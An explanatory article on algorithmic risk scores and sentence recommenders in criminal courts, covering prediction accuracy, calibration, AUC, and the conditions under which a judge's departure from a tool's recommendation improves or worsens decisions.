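# When judges should depart from algorithmic sentencing recommendations

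## What is an algorithmic sentencing recommendation, and what counts as departing from it?

Algorithmic sentencing recommendations are computed outputs that point a judge towards a particular sentence, or type of sentence, while the judge keeps the final decision. Courts in several countries use them. Many come from risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, usually from age and criminal history. Others come from sentence recommenders, which propose a sentence directly, usually after learning from sentences that judges passed in earlier cases. Supporters hope these systems will make sentencing more accurate about risk and more consistent between courtrooms. Whether they do depends heavily on what judges do when they disagree with the output.

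Most algorithms used for risk assessment in criminal justice rely on fairly old, classical statistics, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, adds up nine factors with whole-number weights. The review found only one working system built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

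### One burglary, four possible outputs

In an invented case, a 22-year-old man pleads guilty to breaking into an empty house and stealing a laptop and some jewellery. He has two earlier convictions for theft. Before the hearing, a probation officer interviews him, collects his record and writes a report. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each argue for a sentence. The judge then decides whether to send the man to prison and, if so, for how long. The algorithm's output often arrives inside the probation officer's report, so the judge may have read it before the hearing begins.

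An algorithmic sentencing recommendation may be only a risk score. An officer enters the defendant's age and criminal record, and the judge sees a score such as 7 out of 10. COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in Wisconsin's *Loomis* case, produces such scores. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, counted nine American states where judges received risk assessments at sentencing. Strictly speaking, a score alone is not a recommendation, so a judge who sees a 7 and orders probation has not departed from one. Nobody has specified what sentence a 7 should lead to.

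Some jurisdictions tie the score to a recommended disposition. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, for example, recommends diverting people from prison if their scores are low enough. Albright (2024), who studied bail judges in Kentucky, distinguishes an algorithm's prediction from the explicit recommendation that often accompanies it. The prediction can change what a judge believes about the defendant. The recommendation can also make a mistake less damaging to the judge, since a release that ends badly is easier to defend if the official form recommended it. On Albright's account, a judge might therefore follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it.

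A sentence recommender proposes a punishment without first predicting whether the offender will reoffend. Malaysia has the best-known example. According to the AI Atlas' *Malaysia* (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in that country's criminal justice system, the judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and record, plus the quantity of drugs in a drug case. The system returns a range derived from comparable cases in the states of Sabah and Sarawak. For the burglar, it might propose 14 to 18 months. This range reflects what earlier judges did, including any mistakes they made. It also depends on which judges and years the data cover. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, had criticised the developer for training the system on only five years of cases, from 2014 to 2019.

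A language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, could go further and give reasons for the sentence it recommends. It might recommend 16 months, for example, because the house was empty, the man confessed early, and two appeal decisions on similar facts ended near that figure. In sentencing, this kind of output is still mainly confined to research. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, found a strong correlation between the sentences that language models generated and those that courts had passed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. That is a modest test, since a system could pass it by overlooking whatever makes a case unusual, and the study acknowledges that nobody knows the "correct" sentence. The models'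 writing can resemble a judge's. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT mentioned precedent in 99% of its decisions in a legal experiment, compared with 61% for human judges. Judges already use language models for related tasks. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, describes a federal judge in Texas who has a model turn court filings into a timeline before a hearing.

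### Why a prediction does not settle a sentence

Even if the tool is right that the burglar has a 40% chance of committing another offence within two years, that alone doesn't settle whether he should go to prison, or for how long. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* (2020) requires a federal judge to pass a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve several purposes. The sentence should reflect the seriousness of the offence and punish it justly, which philosophers call desert. It should also deter crime, protect the public from this offender, and provide any training or treatment he needs.

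A risk score bears directly on protecting the public, but only loosely on the other purposes of sentencing. Desert depends on what the man did and how much he was to blame. Deterrence is partly about other would-be burglars, whose behaviour his score does not measure. For rehabilitation, a high score could support a place on a drug programme as easily as a longer prison term. Slobogin (2026) points out in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that many scoring instruments rely on facts that no treatment can change, such as past convictions. Those instruments therefore offer little help in deciding whether something short of prison would reduce the danger.

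The aims also overlap. The Minnesota Legislature's *Sentencing Guidelines* make public safety the primary consideration and also require punishment in proportion to blame and harm. They count previous convictions both as a sign of future risk and as something that may make the new offence more blameworthy. So a judge who thinks the burglar's two thefts have raised the recommended sentence too much might be disputing the forecast, or might accept it and dispute how much blame the thefts add.

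One influential way of ordering these aims is limiting retributivism, a view associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris. It holds that desert is too imprecise to yield an exact sentence but precise enough to rule some sentences out. Desert sets a range, and aims such as public safety may decide where in the range the sentence falls. If the burglary deserves 12 to 24 months, a judge who expects the man to reoffend may choose 22, and a judge who does not may choose 12. Neither may choose 60, even if the man is almost certain to commit another burglary. Versions of the view differ over whether the lower limit binds as firmly as the upper one. On any version, a judge may use a risk score to choose a sentence within the limits, but not to set them.

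### Departures in direction and in degree

A departure, or override, is a judge's decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Minnesota has the clearest terms for the types of departure. Its recommendations are cells in a printed grid, with the severity of the offence on one axis and criminal history on the other. The Minnesota Legislature distinguishes a dispositional departure, where the judge imposes prison although the grid recommends a suspended sentence, or the reverse, from a durational departure, where the judge changes the recommended length of the sentence.

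Departures in degree are harder to count than departures in direction because someone must first decide how much difference matters. In Minnesota, a prison term departs from the grid if it is more than 20% above the listed figure or more than 15% below it. If the listed figure is 20 months, a term of 17 to 24 months follows the recommendation, and a term of 16 or 25 months departs from it.

Whether a sentence counts as a departure can depend on that choice, as a Malaysian case shows. In 2020 a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu convicted a man of possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The system suggested 10 months. The court imposed 12 to deter other potential offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation. The AI Atlas treats the 12 months as a departure, as most readers would. Under Minnesota's rule it would not be one, because 12 months is exactly 20%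 above the recommendation and so still within the permitted range. A Kuala Lumpur assault case is clearer, because the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800.

For the same reason, a rate of agreement means little unless we know how large a difference counts as a departure. MalaysiaNow reported the Khazanah institute's finding that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases, all of which involved rape or drug possession. Some of the other sentences were lower than recommended because of mitigating factors, and some were higher. If differences of a month or two were ignored, the same sentences could show a much higher rate of agreement.

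The distinction between direction and degree can also determine which reasons a judge may give. A 2025 staff paper of the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission describes a court-made rule that reasons about the offender can support only a dispositional departure. If the burglar has found steady work and shows remorse, a Minnesota judge may cite those facts to keep him out of prison but not to take six months off a prison term. A review committee has asked the commission to consider relaxing the rule.

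### How a prediction can be wrong

A false positive is a prediction of an offence that does not happen, and a false negative is a failure to predict one that does. Angwin and colleagues found an example of each in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, 18, was charged with burglary and petty theft after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street and then dropping them. She scored 8, a high risk. Vernon Prater, 41, who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest. Over the next two years, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year prison term.

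Suppose a tool assesses 100 burglars, 37 of whom go on to reoffend. The tool labels 40 of the 100 high risk, and 22 of them reoffend. The other 18 do not, so they are false positives. Of the 60 it labels low risk, 15 reoffend and are false negatives. The tool is right about 67 of the 100.

Now the court lowers the threshold, so that 60 people count as high risk, and 28 of them reoffend. False negatives fall from 15 to 9 and false positives rise from 18 to 32, although the tool is using the same information as before. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress, choosing the threshold is a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and a strict judge and a lenient one may choose differently even if they agree on every fact. They also warn against judging a tool by its share of correct predictions. If fewer than 5% of a group reoffend, a useless tool that never predicts an offence will be right more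 than 95% of the time.

Researchers therefore rely on two measures that do not depend on a threshold. The first is calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If a tool assigns 200 people a 30% risk, about 60 of them should reoffend; if only 30 do, the predicted rate is twice the actual one. Even a well-calibrated tool cannot predict with certainty whether a particular person will reoffend. Slobogin describes an instrument that sorts people into six groups with reoffending rates from around 5% to around 30%, so about 70% of people in even the highest-risk group do not reoffend.

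The other measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Suppose two reoffenders score 8 and 4, and two non-reoffenders score 5 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (all but 4 against 5), so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling every predicted risk would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

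Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, searched for validation studies of 11 widely used tools and found 36. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so the toy example above is at the top of the real range. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration. Both were of Static-99, a tool for sex offenders, and in one of them the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. This gap matters to judges because deciding whether someone is dangerous enough to imprison requires a reliable estimate of how likely that person is to reoffend, which a ranking does not provide.

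Even a tool with decent figures on both measures will miss many offences. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) tested FoVOx, a tool developed in Sweden, on people sentenced to forensic psychiatric care, a special group. Calibration at two years was good and the AUC was 0.71, but a substantial share of the violent crimes came from people in the lower risk categories, because most people were in those categories.

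### Why so much of the evidence comes from bail

Much of the best research on judges and algorithms concerns bail, the decision whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Bail law usually limits the judge to considering the risk that the person will fail to return to court or commit an offence in the meantime. This makes bail decisions comparatively easy to grade, because a judge who jails low-risk people and releases high-risk people is doing badly at the task the law has set.

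Even there the grading is incomplete, because researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem. If a judge releases 60 defendants and jails 40, nobody can check directly what the 40 would have done if released.

At sentencing, a judge who imprisons a low-risk burglar may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and decided that the crime deserved prison. The record shows the same sentence in either case. Bail studies can show whether judges predict better or worse than a tool, which also matters at sentencing, but not whether a sentence that ignored the prediction was a bad one.

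### Two worries about the judge's role

A judge who always follows the recommendation adds nothing to it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should have prevailed. In a courtroom, this bias would waste the judge's main advantage, which is private information, or facts about the case that the judge can see and the algorithm was not given. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples.

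A judge who departs on a hunch, however, may undo the tool's benefit. At the hearing where a judge sees remorse, the judge can also be influenced by the defendant's demeanour or by fatigue at the end of a long list. Such influences produce noise, meaning that similar cases are decided differently for no relevant reason. Slobogin notes that when evaluators adjust a score by hand, they often make it less accurate. Some adjustments rest on speculation, and others count the same fact twice, as when a judge mentally raises the burglar's score because of two thefts it already includes.

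Field evidence so far gives more support to the concern that judges disregard algorithmic recommendations than to the concern that they follow them blindly, which lawyers have tended to emphasize. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance, though in studies of only a few tools, nearly all of them American.

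## Does the algorithm really weigh more than a judge can?

Disregarding a recommendation makes a sentencing decision worse only if the system has some advantage over the judge. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, note that supporters point to big data and advanced machine learning. On that view, a judge who departs from a recommendation is trusting a few impressions over a calculation too large for any person to repeat.

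"Weighing more" can mean several things. The system might consider more facts about the case, its designers might have learned from more past cases than a judge will ever hear, or it might give the same facts the same weight every time, which people find difficult. A system can have one of these advantages without the others, and each calls for a different reply. A judge who notices a fact that the score leaves out can answer the claim that the system considers more facts, but noticing it doesn't make the judge's own weighting more consistent.

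### What the tools take in

The Public Safety Assessment's nine factors are the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and imprisonment. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, an organisation that trains courts to use the tool, four factors go into the score for missing court, seven into the score for a new arrest and five into the warning flag for an arrest for a violent offence. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that judges normally consider these facts anyway, and that they usually have much other information, such as the strength of the evidence, family ties and mental health history.

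A longer list of variables might not have improved the tool's predictions. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the researchers who developed it also tried variables that require interviewing the defendant, and these did not improve prediction.

COMPAS has a broad questionnaire, but by the account of the company that sells it, the risk score does not weigh all 137 of the resulting variables. One question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. The company, equivant, objected to the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, explaining that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency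 in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, put the number of questionnaire items behind the violence score at up to 26. Both counts could be right, since one input may be a subscale that combines a dozen answers.

The published formula for the COMPAS violence score is a weighted sum of only five inputs: the person's current age, their age at first arrest, and subscales for violence, noncompliance, and education or work. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce it from the developer's guide in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, but they found signs that the real calculation treats age in a more complicated way. The main obstacle for a judge trying to follow the calculation is that the developer keeps the weights secret, not that there are too many inputs.

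equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-item formula on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. But other data point the same way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, compared simple models with "black-box" ones, meaning models too complicated for a person to follow. They used records from Broward County and from Kentucky, and tried to predict six kinds of crime over six months and over two years. The black-box models did not do significantly better on any of the twelve tasks. Several simple models also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, although they had the benefit of training on local data.

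Some of these models are small enough to memorise. Rudin and colleagues give one as an illustration, though they don't recommend it. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The burglar from the earlier example is 22 with two convictions, so the rule predicts that police will arrest him again. If he were 23, it would predict that they won't. A judge could easily do this calculation and see how crude it is.

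Adding inputs has not made the tools much more accurate either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and colleagues found a similar range, 0.57 to 0.75, in larger studies of sentencing tools. With smaller studies included, that range widens to 0.42 to 0.82, so in at least one study a tool ranked people worse than chance would. A 2012 analysis of 68 studies had already found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending. The 2026 result for FoVOx is no higher than that. The most likely explanation is that court records contain limited information about a person's future, and that age and criminal history provide most of it.

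### What the judge has in addition

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts and f is the fixed rule that turns them into a score. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is the judge's private information, ε is distracting cues, and g is however the judge turns all three into a prediction.

For the burglar, X includes his age, the present charge and the two thefts. U might include his employer's testimony that he started work last month. A sullen expression during the prosecutor's speech would probably belong to ε. The judge therefore has every fact the tool has, and more. If having more information were what mattered, judges should easily outperform the tool.

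A tool can still predict better than the judge in this model, for either of two reasons. Its designers may have found a better rule by studying more cases, or its rule may do better because it never changes and ε cannot affect it. Suppose the burglar's true risk is 40%, and a judge hearing his case on different days would estimate anything from 25% to 55%, with an average of 40%. The judge is unbiased, but a crude tool that returned 43% every time would be closer to the truth on most days.

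Some evidence suggests that consistency alone is valuable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the bail data of Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), a model trained only to copy judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model had no access to U or to data on who reoffended, so its main advantage over the judges was that it applied their habits consistently.

Private information is also harder to use than it sounds, because a judge has no direct way to tell whether a cue is U or ε. Apparent remorse may reflect real change or good coaching by a lawyer.

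### How many facts judges use

Judges' decisions suggest that they depend mainly on a few considerations, although judges often say they weigh many. In an experiment on bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, a simple rule with two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Under this kind of rule, the judge checks one fact and stops if it points against release, so a steady job cannot help a defendant who has already failed the first check. Dhami (2003) found the same pattern in records from two British courts.

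A simple rule can closely match judges' decisions without describing how they think. Facts in a case file tend to go together, so a rule that uses two of them can often match the decisions of a judge who considered six. A single fact may also reflect many others. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, which the prosecutor had presumably based on the file.

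The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 22,000 bail decisions that 21 magistrates made between 2020 and 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After each hearing, the magistrate either released the person on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or demanded money. Magistrates granted the personal bond in 17.5% of cases. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that matched the decisions about as well as the best such tree.

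For about 18% of the decisions, no tree predicted the magistrate's ruling correctly. The researchers read the records of 100 of these and found an explanation for each: a mistake on the form, information from outside the county that the data lacked, or a detail the database had no field for. Two family assaults, for instance, looked alike in the data, but the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the attack had been more severe. The severity of the attack was part of U, and it plainly matters.

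The researchers then set these cases aside and fitted a decision tree with at most five levels of questions to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of those decisions. Removing the hard cases first raised the match rate considerably. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal, and a new tree matched about 92% afterwards. So a short rule describes most of what these magistrates did, but a tool built on the same rule would miss things they had good reason to notice.

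The magistrates also followed different rules. Manchanda and colleagues paired cases that were similar on the recorded facts. The outcomes matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates had. Unrecorded differences within the pairs would lower both figures, so the gap between them is better evidence than either figure alone. Age mattered to all 21 magistrates, but not in the same way. The trees for two of them gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Defendants of that age would benefit more if magistrates all followed the same rule than if the rule weighed more factors.

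### What people do with more facts and more feedback

None of this shows whether people could use more facts if they tried. Dressel and Farid's best-known experiment seemed to show that they hardly need to. They recruited 400 online workers and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, with seven facts such as age, sex, charge and criminal record. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the workers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. Neither result is impressive, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right a little over half the time.

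Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the study's design favored the workers. The workers saw only facts that predict reoffending, whereas a real file also holds victim statements, finances, family history and much else that may mislead. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, while judges rarely find out what became of the people they sentenced.

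Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. Under the original conditions they replicated the original result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then tested predictions of violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83% and people without it 60%. The participants overestimated the danger even though the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare such arrests were.

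The 89% figure is less impressive than it looks, because predicting no violent crime for anyone would have scored the same. But a large part of forecasting well is knowing that an outcome is rare and sticking to that knowledge when a particular case looks alarming. This can be learned from a record of past outcomes, but mostly not in a courtroom.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of more information by raising the number of facts from five to fifteen, with additions such as education, employment and drug use. Their statistical models became better at ranking people by risk, but the participants improved little or not at all. In data from one southwestern state, the half of the group that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, compared with 50% expected from picking at random. The figure was 74% for an established checklist and 80% for the researchers'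 own model.

The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, so judges might do better. But the task was easier than working from a real case file, because every added fact was relevant and none contradicted another. Fifteen facts take less than a minute to read. If people already struggle to combine that many, then even a modest checklist can weigh more facts than a person can, in the limited sense that it combines them properly, though a judge can still read and understand every one.

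### Which systems have which advantage

The lasting advantage of the scoring instruments that most courts use is consistency. They also draw on far more past cases than any judge could. The Public Safety Assessment's developers, for example, used about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. But the resulting points table fits on a page, and a judge can learn it. The table may also be wrong for a particular court. Wang and colleagues found that models trained in one place tended to do worse in another, and they recommend local training and regular updates. Even a judge who has memorised the table may apply it differently on a bad afternoon, while the tool applies it the same way every time.

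A short public formula also lets the judge see whether a fact is already in the score. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who does not know how many points age or criminal history contributed cannot easily place a new drug treatment programme on the same scale. The judge can at least try to do this with the Public Safety Assessment, but can only guess with a secret score, even one with few inputs.

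Sentence recommenders have a stronger claim to the advantage of drawing on past cases. The Malaysian system takes in only a handful of facts about an offender, fewer than any magistrate hears. But no magistrate can remember what every colleague in two states imposed for similar crimes, and the Texas results suggest that judges may differ from one another more than they realise. Those cases still give the system no information about whether the sentences worked.

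Machine-learning tools could in principle take more into account. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from random samples of past cases and combines their answers. It can pick up combinations that a points table misses, such as a type of conviction that signals danger only in younger people, and no one could work through its trees by hand. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) examined the effects of the forecasts, which apparently left the overall release rate unchanged but changed which prisoners the board released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other such system, but *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) describes a large city's probation department that began using random forests in 2007 to decide how closely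 to supervise people, and has retrained its tool twice.

The extra complexity may not improve predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed and suggest that machine learning helps most with rich data such as text, audio and video, whereas risk tools usually use a short list of facts. A random forest that uses age, charges and convictions may combine them in ways a judge cannot follow, but it has no more information than a points table based on the same facts.

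The premise holds more fully for a system that works from the whole case file, such as a language model. It could read hundreds of pages of reports and statements that a judge with a heavy caseload would only skim. The judge could then no longer assume that the calculation left out the employer's letter, and would have to ask how much weight the system gave it.

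## When would a departure improve the decision, in theory?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten, so an actuarial table puts his chance of going this Friday at 90%. But Glotz has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that should put the chance near zero. A "broken leg" has become shorthand for a fact that the formula leaves out and that plainly changes the answer. For the 22-year-old burglar, it might be a car crash, a week after the probation officer calculated his score, that left him unable to walk.

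Meehl agreed that people can notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions checked in the same way as the table. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the end of Meehl's book, where Meehl imagines a clinician insisting that this case is different. Meehl's answer is to count how often the clinician is right when he says this, and to ignore him if the table still does better. On this view, a judge's certainty that a case is exceptional should carry weight only if past cases that felt exceptional usually turned out to be so.

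Recht argues that formulas do well because people score predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 offenders have identical recorded facts, and 40 of them will reoffend. Someone with only those facts cannot tell which 40, so the best single prediction for everyone is 40%. Its average squared error is 0.24 (counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0). Now suppose a judge departs from that prediction, putting 50 of the offenders at 20% and the other 50 at 60%. If the judge's impressions are unrelated to who reoffends, the error rises to 0.28. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second reoffend, it falls to 0.20. The same departures therefore improve the predictions only when the judge has information about who will reoffend that is missing from the recorded facts.

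This argument depends on the formula's rates being right for the people in front of the court. Recht warns that such rates go out of date as populations change, often faster than anyone updates them. A judge who knows that the tool predates a large new drug treatment programme may have good reason to distrust it, but that reason applies to every defendant the programme reaches, not just one unusual person.

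### People see too many broken legs

Researchers have spent decades comparing formulas with "clinical" prediction, meaning a professional's informal judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, of the 136 comparisons in that paper, the formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were within about five percentage points in 48%, and the professional was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

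*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, in which interviewers rated prisoners' prospects before the parole board decided. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year about a quarter of the released prisoners had failed on parole, and none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules, all of which the interviewers also knew, had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the interviewers' ratings of how likely someone was to commit assault had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the new crime, while past heroin use alone had a correlation of 0.45. The comparison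 leaves out prisoners whom the board refused to release, and the interviewers may have judged those prisoners most accurately, but the board released about 85%.

A closer test of departures is to show people the formula's answer and let them change it. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tried this, people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, researchers asked participants to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them, correctly, that of the leading candidates, the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Applying that rule in every case would have produced 14 correct answers, and both experts and novices averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the novices, apparently because they used the rule less often. In an earlier study, experienced diagnosticians given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis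 also did worse than the rule alone. More recent results are only somewhat better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies in which the person with algorithmic help outperformed both the unaided person and the algorithm in only 16.

Dawes found one reason for this after the psychology department at Oregon agreed to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. For a year, he secretly sent on for review any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength.

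Judges can easily make the same mistake. A letter from the burglar's employer seems to set him apart from other people with a score of 7. But if most people who score 7 have a similar letter, the reoffending rate for that score is already based mostly on people with letters. A judge who sees one defendant at a time has no easy way to find out how common such letters are.

Experts do sometimes know something relevant that a formula leaves out. Dawes and colleagues mention a study of critically ill patients in which a specialist who had examined each patient predicted better than a scoring system. The examination probably revealed something that the system lacked. However, a later version of the system outperformed doctors' judgement.

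### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each predict whether an offender will reoffend. The algorithm is right with probability a and the judge with probability h. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Provided their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is the judge is:

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

When the judge and the algorithm disagree, the chance that the judge is right equals the chance that the judge is right and the algorithm wrong, divided by the chance that they disagree. If the algorithm is right in 70% of cases and the judge in 65%, and their errors are independent, this is 44%. In 1,000 cases, they would disagree in 440, with the judge right in 195 of those and the algorithm in 245. A judge who departed at every disagreement would get 650 cases right instead of 700.

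A judge who predicts less accurately than the algorithm overall can still improve decisions by departing selectively. Suppose that in 60 of the 440 disagreements the judge knows some strong private fact and is right 48 times. Departing only in those 60 cases gains 48 correct decisions and loses 12, for a total of 736. The judge is right in only 39% of the other disagreements, but the two together can do better than either could alone, but only if the judge can identify the 60 cases.

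The independence assumption is unrealistic because the judge and the algorithm both use the defendant's age and record, so they tend to make the same mistakes. With independent mistakes, both would be right in 45.5% of cases. If shared facts raise that to 55%, only the judge is right in 10% of cases and only the algorithm in 15%. They then disagree less often, and the judge is right in only 40% of the disagreements. However the mistakes are related, the less accurate of the two will be right in fewer than half of disagreements.

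Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, consider a person who is less accurate than an algorithm and accepts its answer whenever the two agree. They prove that the final decisions will be more accurate than the algorithm's if, and only if, the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They checked this against seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer. In three studies, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the system's. In the other four, the clinicians' overrides were right 39% to 49% of the time.

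One of those four studies, on knee scans, matches the formula closely. The radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time and the system's 80%, so the formula predicts that the radiologists would be right in 44% of disagreements. They were right in 223 of 507 (44%). They kept their own answer in 440 of the 507, and their final answers were right 77% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the system every time.

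Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system can discourage people from intervening, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. In all four studies, the clinicians kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements, and most of those overrides were mistakes. In the three successful studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system to begin with.

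### When the two mistakes are not equally bad

Counting correct answers treats a false positive and a false negative as equally serious. McLaughlin and Spiess avoid this in their model of hiring by giving separate weights to rejecting a good worker and hiring a bad one. The same approach can apply to a judge considering prison only to prevent further crime. If a preventable offence is three times as bad as a needless prison term, prison is the better choice once the risk of reoffending passes 25%. If the needless prison term is three times as bad, the risk must pass 75%.

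A departure to a harsher sentence can be right even if the defendant probably won't reoffend. Suppose a tool estimates a burglar's risk of reoffending at 20% and recommends probation because the court has set the threshold at 25%. The judge then learns that the burglar made a credible threat to a neighbour, which raises the risk to 30%. He still probably won't reoffend, but the judge should depart because the risk now exceeds the court's threshold.

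A judge might imprison a defendant with a 20% predicted risk of reoffending because the judge thinks the court's threshold for prison is too high. This judge accepts the forecast but disagrees with the court about how much risk justifies prison, which is a value judgement. Records of later offences can't show who is right, so such departures shouldn't count as successes or failures when assessing the judge's forecasting.

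### How far should one fact move a prediction?

Some facts known to the judge but not the algorithm are strong enough to outweigh almost any score. A fact's strength can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders it is true of divided by the share of non-reoffenders it is true of. Suppose 1,000 people have a predicted risk of 20%, so 200 will reoffend. If a fact is true of 5% of the reoffenders and 50% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 0.1. It is then true of 10 reoffenders and 400 others, so the risk among people it applies to is 10 in 410, or about 2.4%.

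People without the fact include 190 reoffenders and 400 others, so their risk is 32%, above the original 20%. A judge who lowers the estimate for defendants with the fact but leaves it unchanged for everyone else will underestimate risk overall.

The calculation goes badly wrong if the score already includes the fact. Suppose the offender is 60 years old and the tool counts age. His record alone might have given a risk of 71%, which the tool reduced to 20% because of his age. A judge who then applies the same likelihood ratio for age again will arrive at 2.4%. The judge would expect 24 out of 1,000 people like him to reoffend, when 200 actually would.

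Double counting can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. People with steady jobs tend to be older and have shorter records, and the score already counts age and record. Suppose a steady job is half as common among reoffenders as among others overall, but 80% as common when comparing people with the same score. If a defendant with a steady job has a score that implies a 20% risk, the judge needs the 80% figure, which lowers the risk to 17%. Ordinary experience in court is more likely to suggest the overall figure, which would lower it to 11%.

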